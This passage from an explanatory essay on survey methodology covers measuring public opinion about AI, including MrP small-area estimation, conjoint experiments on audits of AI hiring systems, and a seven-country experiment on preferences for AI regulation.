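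The main drawback of panel surveys is dropout. If a fifth of participants leave between each wave and the next, researchers who need 1,000 people in the fourth wave have to recruit about 1,950 for the first. Those who stay may be more interested in AI than those who leave, and answering the same questions repeatedly may make them pay more attention to the subject.

### Opinion in small areas

Governments often want to know where in the country people are worried about AI, and party votes are not a reliable guide. According to Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI*, views on regulating AI in American states do not follow the usual party divide. Concern about a lack of oversight was highest in Missouri and Washington, and concern about government overreach was highest in New York and Tennessee.

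Interviewing enough people to estimate opinion in every locality is expensive. The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 500 people in each of Iowa's four congressional districts, with margins of error of 5.5 to 6 points. Doing the same in all 435 American districts would take 217,500 interviews.

Multilevel regression with poststratification, often shortened to MrP, needs far fewer. An analyst first fits a multilevel model to a national survey, predicting opinion from characteristics such as age, sex and education, with a separate intercept for each area. The analyst then divides each area's population into types, such as women aged 25 to 34 with a degree, and takes the census count of each type. The estimate for an area is

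sum over all types of (the type's share of the area's population) × (the type's predicted opinion in that area).

Suppose that 35% of graduates and 55% of other people are worried about AI, and that 20% of adults in one region are graduates. Based on education alone, the estimate for the region is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 55, or 51%. But the survey reached only 20 people there, and 14 of them, or 70%, were worried. If regions typically differ by about 5 points for reasons other than education, the model gives the local answers a weight of about one sixth, which raises the estimate to 54%. With 500 local respondents, the weight would be more than four fifths.

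The method is limited by the census data available. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) explains that statistical agencies often withhold detailed local tables to protect privacy, and that censuses rarely record the best predictors of opinion, such as party identification. For opinion about AI, the missing predictors would include AI use and optimism about science.

Even two recorded characteristics can leave a regional estimate uncertain if the census does not publish them together. Suppose that half of a region's adults are under 35 and half are graduates, but no table gives the number of young graduates. If 20% of young graduates and 60% of everyone else are worried, the share of worried adults in the region could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Analysts often assume that age and education are unrelated, which gives 50%. Marbach instead reports the whole range, extending the bounds that Duncan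 and Davis introduced. In a test on Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to distinguish areas of higher and lower support.

An analyst can also estimate the missing counts from a survey. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that this generally makes the results more variable and requires a large probability sample containing most types of people.

Poststratification also cannot fully correct a sample whose members differ from other people in the same demographic groups. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a survey of married women recruited on Twitter, 46% of whom had kept their surnames. MrP lowered the estimate for all American women married to men to 29%, and raking, which matches the sample to population totals for one characteristic after another,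 lowered it to 26%. Both corrections assume that women of the same age, education, state and decade of marriage were equally likely to keep their surnames whether or not they used Twitter. An AI survey on an online panel needs a similar assumption, which is doubtful because panel members are probably more comfortable with technology than demographically similar people outside the panel.

### Would a rule raise justified trust?

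The weakest design for this question is a randomised experiment in the country that would adopt the rule. In a vignette experiment, everyone reads a short description of an AI system, and a random half also read that an independent body has audited it. The difference in trust between the halves is the effect of mentioning the audit. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents choose between two invented systems shown side by side, then repeat the task with other combinations of features.

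Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran a conjoint experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices about AI systems that screen job applications. People were 7 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it had an independent bias audit, 16 points more likely if applicants had a right to have a person review a rejection, and 29 points more likely if a person made the decision after the AI made suggestions. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% also raised the probability of choosing a system by 29 points.

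These were hypothetical choices by members of an online panel, and the descriptions did not specify how good the audit or the review was. Still, a regulator can learn from the results that applicants would probably welcome an audit rule, and that it would be a poor substitute for a right of appeal.

Higher trust is not always a good result, because some systems do not deserve it. Flanders and Nungsari cite Busuioc and Maggetti (2026), who argue for calibrated trust, based on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness, rather than maximum trust. People may also trust AI because they distrust the people it would replace. Gillespie and colleagues found that about half of respondents did not feel they understood AI or when and how it is used, so many people have little basis for judging a particular system.

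Suppose that half of all hiring systems are accurate and half are poor, and that 50% of people would rely on either kind. A rule that puts an "audited" label on every system might raise reliance on both kinds to 60%. A rule that makes companies publish audit results might raise reliance on accurate systems to 65% and lower it to 30% for poor ones. Average reliance would fall to 47.5%, but people would be much better at telling the two kinds apart. An experiment can measure this by varying the audit's result as well as whether an audit took place.

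The American experiment varied each system's error rate, which is a partial test. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of an audit differed by less than 5 points between the lowest and highest error rates, a difference they treated as negligible. But the audit effect was only 7 points, so it could still have changed by a large proportion. They also note that a bias audit concerns differences between groups, not the overall error rate.

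### The same experiment in seven countries

Cross-national experiments on AI rules are still uncommon. In the review by Biały and colleagues, about 12% of studies used survey experiments and about 10% compared countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, does both. For this paper, the panel company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each, with quotas for age, gender and education.

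Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The survey randomly assigned each proposal an aim (people's safety or technological innovation), an author (governments or technology firms) and a level (national or international). The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability that people chose a proposal. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The last column gives average agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that AI requires regulation.

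| Country | Safety, not innovation | Governments, not firms | International, not national | "AI requires regulation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | 5.54 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 | 5.30 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* | 5.40 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 | 5.07 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 | 5.28 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 | 4.77 |
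| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 | 5.59 |

Of the seven countries, China has the highest agreement that AI requires regulation but the weakest preference for safety. The experiment suggests that Chinese respondents want government rules, but not mainly to put safety before innovation. Readers who saw only the agree-disagree answers might conclude that the Chinese public is the most worried.

Preferences also depended on what AI was used for. Across all countries, people had no clear preference between governments and firms writing the rules for AI in the workplace, but they preferred governments by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 points for warfare.

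Random assignment makes these results more informative than a correlation between countries. Within a country, wealth, history, the questionnaire's translation and the panel are the same for proposals that promise safety and proposals that promise innovation, so they cannot create a difference between the two. Habits of answering also cancel out. Respondents chose the first proposal on the screen 56% of the time, but safety appeared as often in the second proposal as in the first. A regression comparing countries with and without a safety law would not rule out these influences.

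Randomised experiments can still give biased estimates. If an experiment asks people to agree or disagree and 30% agree with everything, only the other 70% can respond to the audit, so the measured effect will be 30% too small. A selective panel can also bias the estimate when the effect differs between people. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among professionals and managers with high incomes and high education than among people with none of these advantages. A panel with too many of these professionals and managers would understate the preference.

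Correcting for selection makes estimates less precise. Only 5% of the Indian sample had a low level of education, and the weights counted some respondents 17 times as heavily as the average. Based on the published spread of the weights, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much precision as 300 equally weighted ones, and the 2,012 Americans about as much as 1,900. This is why the estimates for India are less than half as precise as those for the United States.

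The experiment measured support for types of rules, not trust in AI systems under those rules. It also does not explain why Britain and China differ, because that question still rests on a comparison of seven countries.

### Will a finding from another country hold here?

The least demanding reliable design is to repeat a foreign survey experiment on a small scale at home. Without this, a government can only use the variation in results across other countries to judge how far its own public might differ.

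Putting safety first had an average effect of 12.5 points across the seven countries, with a standard deviation of 8.3. For an eighth country drawn from the same population, the 95% prediction interval runs from about −9 to 34 points. All seven estimates are positive, which is some evidence about the direction of the effect, but the interval is too wide for a ministry to predict its size. The preference for governments over firms is even harder to generalize to another country, because it is clearly positive in four countries and clearly negative in Brazil.

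Adding foreign countries would narrow the prediction only a little. With 12 countries and the same average and spread, it would still run from about −6 to 32 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between countries. A sample of 500 people at home would measure the effect to within about 3 points if it needed little weighting, as in the United States, and about 6.5 points if it needed as much as in India. Wang and colleagues paid participants an average of £0.84 each, so paying 500 people for a similar task would cost about £420. A sample that represented the public would cost considerably more, but much less than a new international survey.

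### One budget, two designs

Suppose a standards body has $240,000 to find out whether independent audits would raise trust in AI systems that screen job applications. In this invented example, translation and set-up cost $5,000 per country, a one-question interview costs $3, and a longer interview with an experiment costs $10.

| | One statement | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 | 12 |
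| People per country | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Cost per country | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $240,000 | $240,000 |

In the first design, people in 30 countries say whether they agree that they would trust AI hiring systems more if independent experts audited them. The governance body would learn roughly how popular the idea of audits is among panel members in each country, with a margin of sampling error of about 3 points. It could reasonably use this to decide where to look for political support.

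The body could not rank the countries with confidence, because people in some of them may be more inclined to agree with survey statements. It also could not learn what audits do, because respondents would be predicting their own reactions, and few people object to a check by experts. It could compare countries that already require audits with those that do not. But if ten of the 30 did, and opinion varied as much as excitement about AI does in the Ipsos data, the two groups would have to differ by about 13 points to rule out chance. Even then, something other than the audit laws might explain the difference.

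In the second design, people in 12 countries see pairs of hiring systems and choose one from each pair. Each system is randomly assigned no audit, an audit with an unpublished result, a published pass or a published finding of serious faults. Other features, such as review by a person, also vary. With nine pairs per person and Lundgren and Tallberg's precision, the body could estimate the difference between any two audit outcomes to within about 2.5 points in a country whose sample needed little weighting, and about 5 points in one whose sample needed as much as India's.

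The body could then tell, for each country, whether a published pass makes people more willing to accept a system and whether a published finding of faults makes them less willing. If an audit with unpublished results raised acceptance as much as a published pass, the body would have good reason to require publication, because calling a poor system "audited" would make people more willing to accept it.

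The experiment would give the body only an imprecise prediction for countries outside the study. With only 12 country effects, it also could not explain why countries differ, because a correlation with a national characteristic would have to exceed about 0.58 to be distinguishable from zero. Respondents' choices would remain hypothetical, and the sample would still exclude people who do not join panels. Even so, the second design is the better purchase for writing an audit standard. Adding a balanced question about audits would cost little and supply most of what the first design offers for those 12 countries.

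### Reading a country chart

- Check who answered. If the notes describe a sample as online, urban or more educated than the population, the figure describes that group.
- Read the exact question. Agreement with a single statement is harder to compare between countries than a choice between two opposing views.
- Look for a named use of AI. Opinion about "AI" may not apply to medical, hiring or police systems.
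- Count the countries behind a trend line, not the respondents.
- Cover the two or three most unusual countries and see whether the pattern remains.
- If the text makes a claim about people, such as richer or older people, look for a comparison of individuals within the same country.
- If it makes a claim about causes, look for a randomised experiment or, failing that, repeated interviews with the same people.
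- If it treats high trust as success, look for evidence that the AI systems in that country work well enough to deserve it.
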